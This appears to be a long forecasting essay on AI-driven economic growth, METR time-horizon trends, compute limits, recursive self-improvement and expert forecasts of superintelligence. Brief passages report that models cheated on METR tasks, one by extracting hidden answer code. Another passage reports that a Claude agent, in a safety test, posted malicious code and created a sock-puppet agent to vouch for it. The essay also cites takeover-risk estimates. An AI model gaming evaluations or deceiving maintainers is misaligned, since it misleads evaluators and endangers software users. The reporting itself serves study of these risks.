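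The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, partly because progress in one field, such as chips, makes research in other fields more productive.

Double-digit growth may not need this assumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets its one-year doubling with no technological improvement beyond full automation, and the AI workers in the table above produce 15% growth without any research. But nobody sells a $20,000 AI worker that can do everything a person does, and making one will probably take a lot of research.

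*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) offers some evidence that research matters. Sytsma, of the research organisation RAND, ran many simulations of the years to 2045, comparing an economy where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them. The economy with agents grew by 4–6% a year on average, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. It grew faster than the other economy by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, but the median gap was 2.6, because a few simulations with explosive growth pulled up the average. The gap reached 25 points or more by 2045 in simulations where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition is cheap, so even his typical result is somewhat optimistic.

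### The bet

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho, but not Imas, agreed to back Moll's view with a bet that US output per person would not grow by 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. Moll and Ho stand to lose $240,000, of which $40,000 is Moll's, and their opponents $60,000 in total, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

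MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Comparing with the previous peak means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Under the terms, only human beings count as people, in case the government ever includes AI systems in the population.

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but neither has to think explosive growth is likely. MacAskill's side may want especially good odds, because $100,000 is worth less to somebody a boom has already made much richer. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine.

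Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth. If output per person grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, it would rise by 76% in total, which is below the bet's threshold. He could also win while AI made people far better off. Trammell gives the example of *The Canterbury Tales*, which is now available online in unlimited copies. Readers have moved their spending to new books, so these copies add almost nothing to GDP.

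### What 2028 would have to look like

GDP alone will not settle the argument by 2028. Growth that rises from 2% in 2026 to 10% in 2031 would be about 5% in 2028 if it rose by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 4% if it rose by the same proportion. Moll and Imas's baseline is also 4–5%. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Growth still around 2% in late 2028 would be strong evidence against double digits by 2031, but growth of 4% would fit all of these views.

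Fast growth would also have to spread beyond software. In the two-sector example, the economy grows by 10% only if the sector growing by 30% a year makes up about 29% of spending. If double-digit growth is coming, productivity should therefore be rising very quickly by 2028 in some large industries, such as finance, health care or retail.

Total investment would also have to rise sharply. Kotlikoff (2026) reports in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. That share could rise just because companies build fewer shops and houses, so total investment is a better sign of double-digit growth than AI's share of it.

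Robots would matter more for keeping growth high than for reaching double digits, because growth reaches 15% without them in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. About 60 million Americans work outside offices, sales, management and the professions. If factories made a million robots in 2028, each able to do one person's job, and doubled production every year, they would have made 15 million by the end of 2031, enough to do a quarter of those jobs.

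The most useful early sign is the share of work that AI does. If that share is only 2% in early 2028, as in the modest scenario, rather than 7%, as in the extreme one, it would have to multiply by 2.5 every year to reach 30% by the start of 2031.

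## Measured trends in what AI can do, and how far they can be extended

How much work AI does in 2028 will depend partly on how capable it is by then. Forecasters usually predict this by extending a graph from METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer software tasks. The trend has held up well so far, but it is a worse guide to ordinary office work than many forecasters assume.

### How METR measures a time horizon

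*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR checks the suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length:

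chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The number k measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR originally put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

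The people whom METR times are also new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee two hours. A colleague who knows the code might finish it much sooner.

### The measurements so far

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
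|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Over 16 hours | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | None |

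The horizon doubled about every 197 days from 2019 to 2025. It doubled faster in the later years, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

These numbers depend on which tasks are tested. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The measurements became unreliable as the horizons grew longer. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model with a horizon above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do.

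Cheating by models also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

On 20 November, METR published a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon on these tasks is about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

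The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every 131 days, it would move a predicted date by about five months.

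However, equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The fast growth since 2023 could have come from this easy stretch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past it, and the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from then until the release of Opus 4.5.

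### Extending the line

Anyone who trusted the trend in January 2026 could have used it to predict the horizon in September:

later horizon = current horizon × 2^(days passed ÷ doubling time)

Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and adding ten months gives these results:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 197 days (trend since 2019) | 16 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 27 hours |
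| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 58 hours |
| Measured, GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The long-run trend was far too slow, and the actual result fell between the two faster trends. This is good accuracy for such a simple method, though METR used different sets of tasks to measure the start and the end.

In an informal poll in late 2025, METR's staff gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both have happened, if we accept the new tasks. The Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50, for an average of 0.30, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% both times. Only about a dozen people answered, and both questions were about the same number, so they amount to little more than one test.

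Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR early in the year, made a more detailed forecast. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March, after seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours. That now looks like an overcorrection. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December.

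Insiders had overestimated progress the year before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than half that. So people close to the technology have been wrong in both directions by a factor of about two, which is only a few months of progress.

If the trend continues, going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4). That is about 440 days at the faster rate of one doubling every 131 days, or 665 days at the slower rate of one every 197.

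A model that fails half the time is of limited use, though. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours and would have to double 5.8 times to reach a working month.

| AI completes month-long software tasks | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Four times out of five | April 2028 | May 2029 |

Requiring 80% success rather than 50% delays the date by 10 to 15 months. The true delay may be shorter, because most of the reasonable changes METR (2026) tried making to the method lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. At the faster rate, AI would be doing month-long software tasks fairly reliably by about June 2028, when Amodei predicts powerful AI will arrive. But his definition of powerful AI covers everything a person can do through a computer, not just software.

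Some jobs need a success rate above 80%. If we extend Mythos Preview's curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. That figure is very rough, because Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty in that range. METR also says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon properly.

Extending the line from 40 hours in September 2026 to the end of 2031 gives absurd numbers: tasks that would take one person nearly 20 years at the slower rate, and more than 500 years at the faster one. Cotra explains that such lengths mean little because a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, unlike an hour of debugging, which can't usefully be divided among several people. Once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might plan a project of any size while others carry out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this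 would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but she thinks it could go surprisingly far in software.

### From tests to paid work

Most of METR's original tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. METR found that AI's success rate is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

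The November update therefore included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design a new test of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They have made some progress in test design. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

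The gap between tests and real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's published data on tasks their employees give to AI. The horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons estimated from the same models' scores on general tests were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap probably comes from how people measure it. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible for anyone, for example because a file is missing, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On Mythos Preview's curve, that would reduce a horizon of 3.1 hours to 36 minutes. Employees also know their projects, so they might need 20 minutes for something that would take one of METR's newcomers an hour. Together these effects would produce a gap of about 15-fold, less than half of what Naam found.

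A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved equally fast at both kinds of task, real work would lag METR's tests by 1.8 years at the faster rate and 2.7 years at the slower one. Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates did, which is more worrying for anyone relying on the trend.

Tests that use paid work show rapid progress from a low start. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

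An agent with a 41.3% success rate can already save a client money. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $50. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer when it fails, the average cost is:

$20 + $50 + 0.587 × $500 ≈ $364

The client saves 27%, but still hires a freelancer for most projects. If the score keeps rising by three points a month, it will be about 68% in August 2027, the date by which Suleyman expects white-collar tasks to be fully automated. If the odds of success keep growing exponentially at their recent rate, the score will be about 87%. Neither score would mean full automation, even of self-contained freelance projects.

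FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a similar standard to software. It grades AI's changes to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept them. This is harder than passing an automatic test, because maintainers also care whether they can understand and change the code later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

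Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks that Epoch's employees do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff are demanding judges because they know exactly what they want, but most employers are demanding too.

### Reliability and robots

AI can also be unreliable at easy things. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, they averaged 86%. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those errors than with text.

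Small error rates add up in long jobs. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right and a job has 20 steps, it finishes the job without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). Agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, which is how they manage week-long software tasks. Correction is harder when an agent misreads a picture every time it looks at it.

AI is further behind in robotics, and there is less of a trend to extrapolate. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a language model, but a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and people who get in the way.

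Models made for robots do better at narrow jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one part a minute, it would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to deal with each failure. Without several years of results on the same robot test, we can't calculate a doubling time as METR does for software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for trends in other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

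### What could break the trend

AI has improved partly because companies train each generation of models with far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that this growth could probably continue until 2030, when the largest training run could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Electricity and the supply of chips seemed to be the tightest limits. A single site might be able to draw one to five gigawatts by 2030, as much as one to five large nuclear reactors produce.

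A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold a year, about as fast as computing power, but one that doubles every 131 days grows sevenfold, so something besides computing power must have contributed. A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

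This extra speed may not last. A company could cheaply increase the computing power it used for reinforcement learning tenfold while that was only a small share of its total. Once the share is large, another tenfold increase requires much more computing power overall. The growth rate could then fall back towards the slower trend, even if nothing goes wrong.

Money will probably limit growth in computing power before 2031. American companies already spend about 2.5% of GDP a year on data centres and their equipment. If that doubled every year, it would reach 20% of GDP in three years, which no industry could finance for long. If growth in computing power slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, and the horizon depended only on computing power, the horizon would double about every 390 days instead of every 197. Going from week-long to year-long tasks would then take six years instead of three.

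Training data could also run short. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimated that AI companies would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A shortage would matter more for work that depends on judgment than for programming, where computers can produce new problems and check the solutions.

Trends can also steepen. AI now does part of the research that improves AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that this has already sped up progress.

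Even if the best models improved more slowly, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on a test. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of hard science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year.

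If the slowest of these rates continues, a task that costs $1,000 with AI today will cost about $111 in a year and $1.40 in three years. Most things that AI can do at a high price in 2028 should therefore be cheap by 2031. Total spending can still rise, because people switch to better models and give them more work. At the software company that doubled its code changes, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose twentyfold while the price of any given ability fell.

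## Reasons for and against expecting AI to surpass human intelligence soon

AI will probably go on improving at programming and mathematics, but "surpassing human intelligence" can mean three different things.

The most modest claim, that AI is better than experts at many tasks, is already true. AI plays chess better than any person, reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, and in 2026 proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

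Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030, but he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

The most demanding claim is that AI will also surpass people at physical work, such as nursing and plumbing. This will probably happen last, because even if a superintelligence designed excellent robots, somebody would still have to build hundreds of millions of them.

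Most of the argument is about intellectual work. AI's success in mathematics is some evidence that it will succeed at other intellectual work too, but a system can be good at one task and useless at others, as Deep Blue was with chess. Today's models are far more general. The same model can prove a theorem, write a program and draft a letter, though not equally well.

### Computing power and checkable answers

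Forecasters have long predicted when AI will match people by estimating how much computing a human brain does and when a computer that powerful will be affordable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews these forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050.

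Moravec's first date was clearly wrong, but Kurzweil's and Legg's no longer look absurd. The method's weakness is that a computer as powerful as a brain is useless until somebody finds a way to train it. Companies have found training techniques that keep working as they add computing power, which is the best reason to take the method seriously.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, doesn't expect AI progress to slow soon. He told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). That seems too strong, because spending on data centres can't keep doubling until 2030, and slower growth in computing power would probably mean slower progress.

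Training works especially well where a computer can check the answers. Christiano said that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in AI research. He acknowledged that AI research is "messier" and needs more computing power, but companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it.

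Patel's examples of AI progress that a computer can measure include how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that a model can't cheat and then finding the data to train on.

Patel has a good answer on data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2026 and found that more of the progress came from better texts than from better designs. The texts had improved mainly because researchers filtered them better and generated artificial ones. Filtering and generating texts is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so AI could plausibly learn to do it.

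His answer on cheating is weaker. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). If an AI doing AI research behaved like this, it could report better and better scores without making better AI.

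### How AI could speed up its own improvement

AI already does part of the research that improves AI. METR estimates from an index of test scores that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). When METR included other companies' models, it got only 1.4. Lorica reports that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, help from AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7).

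Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of recursive self-improvement. Once AI can do all AI research, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which write better software, and so on.

This process speeds up only if each improvement adds more to research output than it adds to the cost of the next improvement. Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software quality takes more research than the last:

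time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (rise in research needed ÷ rise in research output)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table shows what happens with two sets of invented numbers.

| | Progress speeds up | Progress fades |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies research output by | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Each doubling multiplies the research needed for the next by | 1.2 | 1.6 |
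| Time for the second doubling | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 1.9 months | 19 months |
| Time for all five | 18 months | 58 months |

When progress speeds up, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into two years, which mathematicians call a singularity. In reality, a shortage of chips or something else the formula leaves out would stop the process first. When progress fades, software still improves, but more and more slowly unless the company buys more computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth.

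Past growth in software quality and research effort offers some evidence about which case is more realistic. For example, if research effort doubled while software became four times as good, each doubling of effort produced two doublings of quality. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software quality has probably grown faster than research effort, which suggests that progress would speed up.

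However, companies' computing power for experiments also grew enormously in those years, so giving researchers all the credit overstates the value of extra researchers. Epoch AI adds that only so much research can be done in parallel. A thousand more researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for making more chips. But a chip factory takes years to build, so the routes more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower.

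### Three models of the loop

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has only eight adjustable numbers. Its formula for research output is:

research output = (researchers ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated))^α × computing power^ζ

If AI does half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles their effective labour. If AI does 99% of the tasks, effective labour rises 100-fold. But in the middle of METR's range, α, the exponent on labour, is only about 0.21, because research depends more on computing power than on labour. A hundredfold gain in labour therefore multiplies research output by only about 2.6 (100^0.21 ≈ 2.6).

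If METR's middle values are right, progress would keep slowing at a company that automated all its research but bought no more computers. This is because each doubling of software efficiency would multiply research output by 1.16, but the next doubling would need 1.57 times as much research.

METR forecasts that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research in 2032. It assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that companies hire more researchers. In most of its simulations, AI software becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035. AI could therefore surpass the people who build it even without runaway self-improvement.

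The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and METR calls its inputs "basically educated guesses". METR can't test it against earlier years, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. One of the guesses, an α of 0.21, already looks doubtful, because it implies that AI would have to do about 92% of Anthropic's research tasks to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Perhaps labour matters more than METR assumed, or AI helps researchers choose better experiments, either of which would make the loop stronger. But the estimate of 1.7 may also be too high.

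The AI Futures Model accounts for research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same computing power, so improving taste can raise output even when all of that power is already in use. In the model, AI first takes over all coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and then improves itself without them. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of that point, while in others self-improvement stalls until the company developing the AI gets more computing power.

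In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2032. His date was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. His forecast therefore implied a less than 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031, though it predates the breakthroughs of 2026. METR criticises the model for depending too much on how time horizons grow, since changing one assumption about that growth can move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

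Davidson and colleagues add progress in other fields, such as chips, and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In one simulation, having AI do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

In the table's invented example, progress slows because each doubling multiplies research output by 1.2 but multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 1.6. If better chips and more money multiplied output by another 1.5 each time, output would grow by a factor of 1.8 per doubling and progress would speed up. But if AI took over all software research in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, six years from then would be 2034. So in this model, an explosion could happen without producing superintelligence by 2031.

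### What AI researchers expect

Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He thinks the risk is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can (Wells, 2026, in *Driverless*).

A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and around a 10% risk of AI takeover over the same year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he had changed his view because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month and METR's findings at Anthropic.

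Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. He is unlikely to be promoting a product, since he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. But his evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, while his forecast covers almost everything people can do.

Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. His main point was that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are different things. He compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This is a good reason to fear superintelligence, but it doesn't show that it is near. Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he treated one part of their work as the whole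 job, and it is easy to make the same mistake when generalising from mathematics.

Other specialists disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mostly about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives another estimate, which had recently almost doubled from about 15%.

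| Forecaster | Event | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | November 2027 | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | AI does all AI research | End of 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Redwood Research | AI does all AI research | End of 2028 | Just under 30% |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion from software alone | November 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Explosion from software alone | November 2029 | 10–20% |

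These people all study AI closely, so knowledge of the field doesn't settle the question. Where they work may influence their answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 specialists for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. If that happens, outsiders may not know when AI has overtaken human researchers.

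### Skills that may not carry over

The simplest objection is that AI has improved most where computers can check its work, and much intellectual work can't be checked this way. Programmers can test code in seconds, for example, whereas it may take ten years to learn whether a treaty was wise. Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it may not apply to more complex work.

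The best reply is that methods invented for one kind of work have often helped with others. Patel points out that researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and generating images too. Companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many other things. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, including work that computers can't grade.

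AI's skills carry over from one kind of work to another, but unevenly. Even after AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, Patel needed a human video editor. Progress on work without clear answers will probably continue to lag, and a lag of a few years would delay superintelligence beyond 2031.

### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes much more useful over six months by making mistakes and being corrected, while an AI model mostly stays the same between releases. A company can give the model notes about past mistakes, but notes are a poor substitute for practice. Someone who had read 100 pages about a client's tastes would edit that client's videos worse than someone who had spent six months editing them.

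Patel has argued for a year and a half that this weakness limits what AI can do at work. Kokotajlo also considers it one of the two most plausible limits of current methods. The other is that models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing.

Kokotajlo now expects both limits to disappear quickly once AI does all AI research. This is possible because AI research has many measurable targets, so a model might become an excellent researcher before it can learn an ordinary office job. But the argument assumes AI can automate all of AI research while it still learns slowly. Human researchers rely on years of experience with what has failed, much of which nobody wrote down.

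### Experiments take time

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Suppose a researcher spends ten days designing an experiment and analysing its results, and the experiment runs for 30 days. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the project takes 31 days instead of 40, so research goes only 29% faster. Running more projects at once would help, but only if researchers have enough computers.

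OpenAI similarly writes that the tasks hardest for AI will become the important bottlenecks as AI takes over the rest, and that computing power may limit progress more as other limits disappear.

AI researchers could get more from limited computing by testing ideas on small models first, stopping bad experiments early and choosing problems that need more thought and less computing. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift their research in this direction. But small experiments can mislead, because some improvements that work in a small model fail in a large one. Limits on experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt that ten years of progress will fit into one, but not to doubt that the pace of progress could double or triple.

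### Whether AI needs new methods

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own AI company, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text describes only a small part of what people know about the world. He wants AI to build "world models" by watching what happens around it, so that it can predict the results of its actions. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because the teenager already knows how objects move.

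This objection is strongest for physical work, where AI is still far behind. It is weaker for computer work, because language models have kept acquiring abilities that critics expected to require new methods. Patel and Han's finding also counts against it, since companies have made much of their recent progress by training familiar kinds of model on better data.

Even if LeCun is right, AI might help to discover the methods he wants. It has already invented a new code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. Researchers would also find it easier to recognise a better way for machines to learn than a wise treaty, because they could train a model with it and measure the result. But nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen, so LeCun's objection should make forecasts of superintelligence less certain as well as later.

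### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether "surpassing human intelligence" is a useful idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence isn't a single scale on which AI can overtake people. They prefer to ask how much power AI has to change the world. People became powerful mainly through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge rather than bigger brains, and they can use AI as another tool.

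They also argue that in many areas, people already perform about as well as possible. For example, an unforeseeable scandal may decide an election, so even a superintelligence might predict the result little better than a good team of forecasters. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

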